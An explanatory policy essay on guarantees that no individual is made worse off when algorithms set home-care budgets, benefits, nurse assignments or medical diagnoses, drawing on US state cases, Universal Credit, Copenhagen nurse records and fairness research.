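The lawsuit led Idaho to guarantee that clients' budgets will stay at the highest level they have received since 1 July 2011 until a new model is ready, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* says the court order that restored the old budgets was worth about $30 million a year. That averages about $8,300 for each of the 3,600 participants, though the actual amounts must have varied widely. The $30 million figure comes from the organisation that represented the clients.

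Under the settlement, which the court approved in January 2017, Idaho was meant to have a new formula in place within two years. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found that the state still did not have one in March 2025. The publisher of the state's chosen assessment had refused to let clients see the manual, and stopped working with Idaho after the judge ruled that clients must sometimes have access to it. The state had also delayed using the new assessment while it received extra federal money during the pandemic, because it would have had to run the old one alongside it. The judge held the department in contempt, partly because it had chosen to delay without asking him for more time. The state was still choosing a replacement assessment that September, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

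The guarantee was intended to last about two years but lasted more than eight, and it could still lose value. If a client's budget stayed at the same dollar amount while the price of care rose by 3% a year, it would buy about a fifth less care after eight years.

#### Missouri's two sets of criteria

Missouri protected clients without a court order. Its eligibility rules for home care dated from 1982, and the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services argued that the rules measured symptoms instead of needs. From late 2021, the state scored each person under both the old criteria and a new algorithm, and accepted anyone who qualified under either. This was the better-of-two rule from the A-level case, and it covered new applicants as well as existing clients.

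Missouri used both sets of criteria mainly to meet the conditions of pandemic-era federal funding (Highland 2024, *Level of Care Transformation Update*). The guarantee ended when those conditions did. In *9817 ARPA Maintenance of Effort Lifted*, Highland (2024) told care providers that only the new algorithm would count from 1 October 2024. Existing clients would keep their care until their next scheduled reassessment, so the change would reach most of them within about a year.

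KBIA's *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care* (2024) reports that 7,708 people who would have failed the old test gained eligibility over nearly three years, and that 7,818 people were at risk of losing their care when the old test ended. The two groups were nearly equal in size, but Missouri admitted the first up to three years before the second faced losing care.

In the meantime the state paid for both groups. The 7,818 people who qualified only under the old criteria made up about 11% of the 68,000 on the programme each month. If their care cost as much per person as everyone else's, protecting them took about 11% of the programme's spending, though people who fail a test of need may use less care than average.

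Running both tests also let care providers see which clients would fail the new one, whereas the people made worse off in the other cases were rarely visible. One provider expected to lose 18% of her 370 clients and thought most of them would still need help. Legal aid lawyers described a 70-year-old woman who weighed less than 100 pounds, had had a stroke and would lose 40 hours of care a week. The state's training slides advised staff to "put a positive spin on ineligibility".

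Existing clients have little protection by default. In 2026, for example, Missouri limited some services to 49 hours a week, including for people already receiving more. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Memorandum for Home and Community-Base Services Staff and Stakeholders* says that a reduction is not an "adverse action" because legislation requires the limit, so staff need not send the usual adverse action notice.

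#### Cash protection under Universal Credit

The United Kingdom offered a different kind of guarantee when it replaced six older benefits with a single payment, Universal Credit. If the government told someone to move to Universal Credit and their payments would have fallen, a monthly top-up covered the difference. People who moved earlier because their circumstances had changed generally did not qualify.

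The top-up shrinks as the ordinary payment rises. Suppose someone received £1,000 a month before the move and qualifies for £900 under Universal Credit. She gets a top-up of £100. If her ordinary payment then rises by £25 a month each year, the top-up falls by the same amount and disappears after four years. Her total stays at £1,000 a month for those four years while prices rise. She can also lose the whole top-up at once, for instance if she starts or stops living with a partner.

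| | Idaho | Missouri | Universal Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people keep | Their highest budget since July 2011 | Eligibility, if they pass either test | Their cash total on the day they move |
| Who benefits | Clients with a higher earlier budget | Existing clients and new applicants | Existing claimants told to move |
| How it ends | When a new formula is ready | At the next reassessment after the old test ends | Gradually, or after certain changes in a person's life |

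The gradual British approach suits cash benefits better than home care. A family can usually cope with a payment that buys 2% less each year. But a client who passes Missouri's test one year and fails it the next can go from 40 hours of care to none, a sudden loss of the sort a guarantee should prevent.

### Two people with the same needs

Suppose two women in Arkansas have the same condition and no family nearby. In 2015, a nurse gave one of them 56 hours of home care a week. The other applied in 2016, and the algorithm gave her 32. The algorithm would now give the first woman 32 hours too, but a hold-harmless guarantee lets her keep her 56.

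The first woman then has 24 more hours than the second, only because she applied earlier. The guarantee satisfies the no-individual-loss rule because the second woman never had a higher allowance to lose, but the state could have divided the same 88 hours equally and given each woman 44.

If 32 hours are enough, the state is giving the first woman 24 hours a week that she could manage without. If 32 hours are too few, the guarantee protects her but leaves the second woman without adequate care. The guarantee may also make the shortage harder to notice, because existing clients don't lose hours. People who lose hours know what they are missing and have a reason to sue, so they are the most likely to expose an inadequate system. A new applicant may not know that anyone ever received more.

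#### The case for protecting existing clients

Existing clients may have made choices that they cannot easily reverse. Bradley Ledgerwood's mother gave up a job with the county to look after him, and the programme paid her for some of the hours she spent on his care. When the state cut those paid hours, she could not simply get her old job back. The Boston parents also argued that they had relied on existing arrangements, but her case is stronger because she had given up her job and the programme replaced only part of the lost pay.

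Fries, who supports the use of such algorithms, recommended that states either let existing clients keep their care or reduce it gradually. He noted that many of these clients would not live very long. The cost of a guarantee therefore soon falls. If 15% of protected clients leave the programme each year, only about 44% remain after five years, and the guarantee's total cost is less than seven times its first-year cost.

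Cuts may also save less than they seem to. The Idaho clients' lawyers said the money available for someone in an institution was three times the cost of the most expensive home-care plan. Suppose the state cuts $30,000 plans by $10,000 each, and an institution costs $90,000 per client. The state saves $10,000 on each client who stays at home but spends an extra $60,000 on each one who has to leave. If more than one client in seven enters an institution, the cuts cost more than they save.

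#### The case for spending the money on greater need

The opposing argument is that a care budget should go to the people who need care most, regardless of when they applied. Missouri's 7,708 newly eligible people had needs that the 1982 criteria had missed. If the state could afford care for only one group, the no-loss rule would have kept these people out so that existing clients with lower scores could stay. Some of those excluded might have gone into nursing homes, but they would not have counted as worse off under the rule because they had no care to begin with.

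This is persuasive if the new test measures need well. There was little reason to think Idaho's formula did, or Arkansas's software while it was miscoding cerebral palsy. Upturn's *Calculated Need* goes further and argues that eligibility algorithms for home care are political and budgetary tools, not designed to meet people's needs. That may be too sweeping, since a state with a limited budget needs some way to rank people. But how to rank people and how much to spend are separate choices, and a better ranking does not justify a smaller budget.

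The most defensible policy is probably a temporary guarantee for existing clients, combined with a minimum level of care for everyone, based on need. For example, a state could limit cuts to 10% a year, so that a fall from 56 hours to 32 would take six annual reviews. That would give a family like the Ledgerwoods time to find other work or other help. But extra time does not help someone who will never be able to feed herself, so the minimum has to come first if the state cannot afford both. The minimum would also protect new applicants, whom a guarantee for existing clients does not cover.

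### What public-sector AI rules require

The problem is likely to become more common. Axios reports that Medicaid will impose stricter work requirements and check eligibility more often from 2027, and that states are using AI for some of the administration. General rules on public-sector AI address parts of the problem, but neither the main American example nor the main European one requires that no individual be made worse off.

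In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This category includes systems an agency mainly relies on to decide who can use important government services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. They must also offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Because the memorandum covers only federal agencies, it would not have bound the state departments that ran home care in Arkansas and Idaho. The 2024 memorandum it replaced was closer to a net-benefit test, because under it agencies were not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

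The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits and services. Such systems must use suitable data and have human oversight, and public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use one. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it might not apply to a flowchart like Arkansas's.

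These requirements would have helped with the complaints that succeeded in court. Idaho's data would almost certainly have failed a serious check, and testing might have caught the cerebral palsy error before anyone lost care because of it. But an agency can comply with all of these requirements and still cut a client's hours from 56 to 32. A modest addition would be to make agencies publish, before they adopt a system, how many existing clients would lose care and how much they would lose. Missouri could have produced those figures from the two scores it already calculated for each client.

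## Nurses and infants in Copenhagen: computing an assignment with no expected losers

Arkansas changed home-care hours without first estimating how much its clients would lose. With enough data, an agency could instead estimate how each person would fare under every available decision, exclude those expected to leave anyone worse off, and then choose among the rest. Johansen (2024), in *Optimal Treatment Allocation under Constraints*, shows how to do this using past records of nurses' visits to newborn babies in Copenhagen, though the city never assigned its nurses this way.

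### What a better match could have been worth

In *How do we give children the best start in life?*, Johansen describes how researchers used AI to transcribe almost 100,000 handwritten nurse records, covering all children born in Copenhagen between 1959 and 1967. They linked the records to national registers that follow the children to around age 60.

The programme had 112 nurses. Within a district, chance largely determined which nurse visited which child, much as it determined which judge heard a case in New York. Johansen could therefore compare nurses in the same district to estimate how each child would have fared with each nurse.

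Under the actual assignment, the children's average yearly income as adults was DKK 275,018. The best possible assignment of the same nurses would have raised it by about 4%, to an estimated DKK 286,101, and added about two months of schooling. A simpler "greedy" method, which makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead, would have raised average income to DKK 280,700, about half of that gain.

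Rearranging the same nurses can raise the average only if some of them suit particular children. Write the outcome of child i with nurse j as

y_ij = a_i + b_j + m_ij,

where a_i stands for the child's own advantages, b_j for the nurse's skill with children in general, and m_ij for how well the two suit each other. As long as each nurse sees the same number of children, the a and b terms add up to the same total under every assignment. Only the m terms can change it.

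Graham, Ridder and colleagues studied the same kind of gain in *Teacher-to-classroom assignment and student achievement* (2020), using American schools that had randomly assigned teachers to classrooms. They estimate that the best reassignment within districts would raise average test scores by 0.02 standard deviations and give about half of the pupils a different teacher. This gain is small, but they calculate that replacing the worst 5% of teachers with average ones would add only 0.015.

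### Deleting the pairings that would hurt

Let x_ij be 1 if child i gets nurse j and 0 otherwise. The best assignment maximises

Σ_i Σ_j y_ij x_ij,

subject to each child having one nurse and no nurse having more children than she can visit. Johansen's no-loss version adds one step. Before looking for the best assignment, the program deletes every pairing that is worse for the child than the actual one. If nurse a(i) visited child i, then x_ij must be 0 whenever y_ij is less than y_i,a(i). The actual assignment always remains available, so the total cannot fall. Johansen also proves that the computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem, so a large programme could use the method.

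He gives no figure for how much of the DKK 11,083 gain would remain after this extra step. An invented example with three children and three nurses shows how much could be lost.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B | Nurse C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Child 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Child 3 | 20 | 6 | 10 |

At present, nurse A visits child 1, B visits child 2 and C visits child 3.

| Assignment | Child 1 | Child 2 | Child 3 | Total |
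|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present (A, B, C) | 10 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Best total (B, C, A) | 12 | 7 | 20 | 39 |
| Best without a loser (B, A, C) | 12 | 9 | 10 | 31 |

The no-individual-loss rule prevents a loss of 1 point but forgoes 8 of the 11 available points. Most of the gain comes from giving nurse A to child 3. Child 1 could move from A to B without losing, but child 2 would then have to move from B to C and lose a point. The rule therefore blocks a large gain for child 3 because of a small loss to child 2, even though the two would not be swapping nurses with each other.

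Someone who wants to protect child 2 without an absolute veto could follow Ben-Michael and colleagues and count each lost point λ times as much as a gained one. The best assignment is then worth 12 − λ and the assignment without a loser is worth 3, so the best assignment stays ahead as long as λ is below 9. Few people would give a one-point loss nine times the weight of a gain, but more might if that point separated a child who thrives from one who needs hospital care.

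#### When would the cost be smaller?

A larger programme has more ways to rearrange its nurses. Suppose a fourth child currently scores 10 with nurse D but would score 11 with C, while child 2 would score 8 with D, the same as now. If no other new pairing works well, the best assignment gives A to child 3, B to child 1, D to child 2 and C to child 4. Nobody is worse off, so requiring that no child lose no longer reduces efficiency. With 112 nurses and thousands of children, there should be many opportunities like this.

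Large differences in nurses' general skill would again increase the gain lost under the no-loss rule. Suppose two children would each match the other's nurse better by 1 point, but one nurse is 3 points better with every child. Swapping the nurses raises the total by 2 points, but the child who gives up the better nurse loses 2 points while the other gains 4. Differences in general skill therefore don't change the gain from the best assignment, but they can prevent much of that gain under the no-loss rule.

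Nurses seem to differ in this way. In *Workforce Quality and Early Childhood Development at Scale*, Conti, Cattan and Farquharson (2026) studied a home-visiting programme for first-time teenage mothers in England, where nurses were also assigned almost at random. They estimate that having a nurse who is one standard deviation more effective raises a child's development by 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations. If Copenhagen's nurses differed as much, many children with an excellent nurse could not have switched nurses without being made worse off.

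So we cannot tell from the example whether the no-loss rule would have greatly reduced the overall benefit in Copenhagen. We could find out by running the program with and without the rule on the same estimates. Any agency considering such a rule should make this comparison before debating whether the reduction is acceptable.

#### Tossing a coin between two assignments

In the example, the programme could toss a coin to choose between the best assignment and the one without a loser. Child 1 gets nurse B either way. Child 2 scores 7 or 9, an average of 8, the same as at present. Child 3 scores 20 or 10, an average of 15. Nobody's expected score is lower than under the present assignment, and the expected total is 35, which is 4 points below the best assignment's total instead of 8.

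This would not work for a fixed number of identical places, but it works here because different nurses suit different children. Child 2 may still end up worse off, so the coin toss satisfies the no-loss rule only before its result is known.

Judging by prospects is easier to defend here than in many other cases, because chance largely determined which nurse each child got. If each nurse was equally likely, child 3 could have expected an average of 12 before the draw. The assignment "without a loser" gives that child 10, which is no worse than the result of the draw but worse than its average. The coin toss leaves no child's prospects worse than either the child's result in the draw or the draw's average.

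#### Repaying the child who loses

If the points are money, then under the best assignment child 3 could give one point to child 2. The children would then have 12, 8 and 19, so the programme could keep the whole gain without leaving anyone worse off. In practice, child 3 would not earn the extra income for decades, and nobody could observe what child 2 would have earned with the other nurse. Any payment would have to rely on the estimates.

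Compensation in kind could come sooner. Johansen reports that extended nurse visits were enormously valuable for some babies, such as those with low birth weight. If child 2 were one of them, a few extra visits from nurse C might make up for losing nurse B. But the programme would have to find the nursing time, and taking it from other children would create new losers.

The assignment affects the nurses too. Graham and colleagues note that many American districts give senior teachers some control over where they work, and that schools might have to pay bonuses to move teachers. A no-loss rule that covered both staff and children would rule out moving a nurse to a district she disliked unless the programme compensated her.

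### What the guarantee leaves out

Johansen's method guarantees that no child's *estimated* outcome falls. His conclusion assumes that these estimates are precise, but there is good reason to doubt this, because only DKK 3,768 of the average DKK 27,722 gap he finds between nurses exceeds what noise would produce.

Noise in the estimates is more of a problem when a program searches for the best assignment, because it tends to choose pairings whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose that all 112 nurses were equally good for a particular child, and that each estimate had a typical error of DKK 10,000. The nurse with the highest estimate would still appear to be about DKK 25,000 better than average. Some of the 4% gain may therefore come from errors in the estimates.

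The no-loss step has the same weakness. It keeps a pairing if the estimate is at least as good as the one for the actual nurse, so some harmful pairings will pass and some helpful ones will not. Let s be the share of the variation in estimated differences that reflects real differences. If the real differences and the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the chance that a pairing which looks better is actually worse is

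arccos(√s) / π.

When s is 1, the estimates are perfect, and a pairing that looks better has no chance of being worse. That chance is one in three when s is a quarter and about half when s is close to zero.

The program favours pairings with large estimated gains, which are less likely to leave a child worse off. But with s at a quarter, about one in eight children would actually be worse off even when the estimated gain is two standard deviations. If an agency moved 1,000 children on such estimates, about 125 would be worse off, though the agency could correctly report that it expected no losers.

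The agency could reduce that number by deleting every pairing without strong evidence of a benefit. This would also delete many pairings that would have helped, so more efficiency would be lost. The efficiency lost under a no-loss rule therefore depends partly on how sure the agency wants to be that each person will not lose.

#### Children who look the same at birth

More data could make the estimates more precise, but they would still not be fully individual, because they rely only on traits recorded at birth. Two babies with the same recorded traits get the same estimates for every nurse, even if one of them later develops an illness that only her actual nurse would have noticed. The promise that neither will lose applies only to the average for babies like them, and as the Swedish screening trial showed, one cannot tell from an average how many people lost.

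Johansen could measure income because the children have grown up. A programme using the method to choose among its current nurses would have to wait decades for the same evidence, and most of those nurses would have retired by then. It would need an earlier measure, such as the development scores that Conti and colleagues use, but a nurse who raises those scores may not be the one who raises later income.

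### Promising less, to groups

If a guarantee can cover only averages, its strength depends on how finely the agency divides the children into groups. Suppose children 1 and 2 belong to one group and child 3 to another. The best assignment raises the first group's total from 18 to 19 and the second's from 10 to 20. It therefore satisfies a group-level guarantee with no loss of efficiency, although child 2 loses a point. If child 2 were a separate group, the same guarantee would rule out this assignment.

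#### Groups that prefer their own model

Doctors sometimes have reason to use a patient's sex, age or ethnicity in a diagnosis, because the same symptom can mean different things in different groups. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose two conditions for training separate models for such groups. Let R_z(h) be the share of group z that model h gets wrong. If h_z is the group's own model and h_0 is a pooled model that ignores group membership, then

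R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_0) and R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′) for every other group z′.

The first condition means that the group does at least as well as it would if nobody reported their group, and the second means that it would not do better with another group's model.

Their procedure begins with the pooled model and splits people by one trait at a time, such as sex and then age. It then uses data held back from training to discard any set of models that shows enough evidence of breaking the conditions. The main version of the procedure produced no detectable violations on five datasets. On one of these, about sleep apnea, it raised a group's accuracy by about 31 percentage points. Training a separate standard model for every combination of traits produced violations on three of the five.

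The guarantee covers only a majority in each group. Suppose the model for older women corrects 80 of the pooled model's errors and makes 50 new ones. Most of the women whose diagnosis changes are better off, so the group should prefer its own model. But the other 50 would have received a correct diagnosis if they could have hidden their age and sex.

Ustun and colleagues also use a weaker baseline than the one in Copenhagen. They compare one model with another, so a group could prefer its own model and still do worse than it did with human doctors.

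Small groups are the hardest to protect. Ustun and colleagues derive a group size large enough to make the guarantee reliable, which quadruples when the difference in accuracy halves. With 1,000 candidate models, four groups and a 5% tolerance for failure, the formula gives about 187,000 people per group for a difference of five percentage points. The formula is cautious, so smaller samples may be enough in practice, but few hospitals have samples close to that size.

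*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) includes a harder dataset of skin images, on which separate models for groups defined by sex or age failed to beat the pooled model. The only way to avoid harm was to give everyone the pooled model. According to the paper, its method of choosing harmless models may also fail if future patients differ substantially from those in the data.

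*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) extends the idea to cases where nobody has recorded people's sex or ethnicity. Its method automatically divides people into groups and tries to ensure that each group prefers its own model. This is useful when the law or privacy concerns prevent an agency from collecting demographic data. But the method considers only the groups it creates, so older women, for instance, could be spread across several of them and still do worse on average.

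#### Who has to prove what?

Ustun and colleagues' test treats a group as unharmed unless there is statistically significant evidence of harm. Suppose a new model corrects 12 errors in a group of 400 people but makes 20 new ones, raising the group's error rate by two percentage points. If the two models were equally accurate, a result at least this bad would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the new model would pass at the 10% significance level they used.

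Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, ask whether an alternative to an existing algorithm would be more accurate for each of two groups and also narrow the gap between them. They reverse the burden of proof, presuming that no such alternative exists until the data show otherwise.

An analyst uses part of the data to find a promising alternative and the rest to test it. The alternative must pass a test of accuracy for each group and a separate test of fairness between the groups. The analyst repeats this with different random splits and uses the median result, which makes it harder to get the desired answer by reporting only the most favorable split.

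Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to select patients for an intensive care-management programme. They found that fairness could be improved greatly without reducing accuracy, but they could not establish that a similarly large gain in accuracy was possible without reducing fairness.

Such a finding undermines a common defence of an unequal algorithm, that any fairer one would have to be less accurate. We can conclude much less from it about individual patients. If the programme has 100 places, a better algorithm might be more accurate for both groups and narrow the gap between them, but give 30 of the places to different patients. The 30 patients who lose their places would be worse off, and some of them may have needed the care.

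Auerbach and colleagues' burden of proof seems more appropriate for deciding whether to adopt a new system when a mistake could cause serious harm. But if the model in the group of 400 had corrected 20 errors and introduced 12, it would not have passed an equally strict test either, although it would probably have been an improvement. An agency that always demands proof of improvement for every small group will rarely change anything.

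#### Replacing only the doctors who do worse

Another approach is to replace a person's decisions with an algorithm's only when the algorithm is clearly better than that particular person. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, using data from free check-ups for couples in China who were planning a pregnancy. The data included the doctors' predictions of which pregnancies were at risk and the outcomes of those pregnancies.

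A doctor can miss a risky pregnancy or raise a false alarm about a healthy one. Comparing doctors on only one of these errors would be misleading, because a doctor who declares every pregnancy risky never misses a risky one. Feng and colleagues therefore replaced a doctor only if the algorithm could do better on one kind of error without doing worse on the other. They also allowed for chance, since the typical doctor had only about 400 diagnoses on record.

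By this standard, the algorithm outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. Replacing them with the algorithm and keeping the rest raised the detection rate for risky pregnancies by 46.6% and reduced the false alarm rate by 10.1%. The algorithm replaced 51.2% of doctors who had worked only in township clinics, compared with 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals, so patients with access only to a township clinic may have had the most to gain.

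This comes closer to a no-loss rule than replacing every doctor, because it leaves the better doctors' patients with the decisions they already had. For the other patients, the guarantee covers each doctor's patients as a group rather than individually. Suppose a doctor sees 40 couples with risky pregnancies and warns 12 of them, while the algorithm would warn 16. If the algorithm's 16 include only nine of the doctor's 12, three couples lose a warning. Feng and colleagues' rule would still replace the doctor, provided false alarms did not increase and the evidence was strong enough.

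The comparison also assumes that each doctor applies the same standard to all her patients. A doctor might deliberately be more cautious with a couple who have already lost a pregnancy, because a missed warning would be especially painful for them. Her overall record could then look worse than the algorithm's, much as a New York judge's values could look like errors. Replacing her would mean less caution for the couples who most wanted it.
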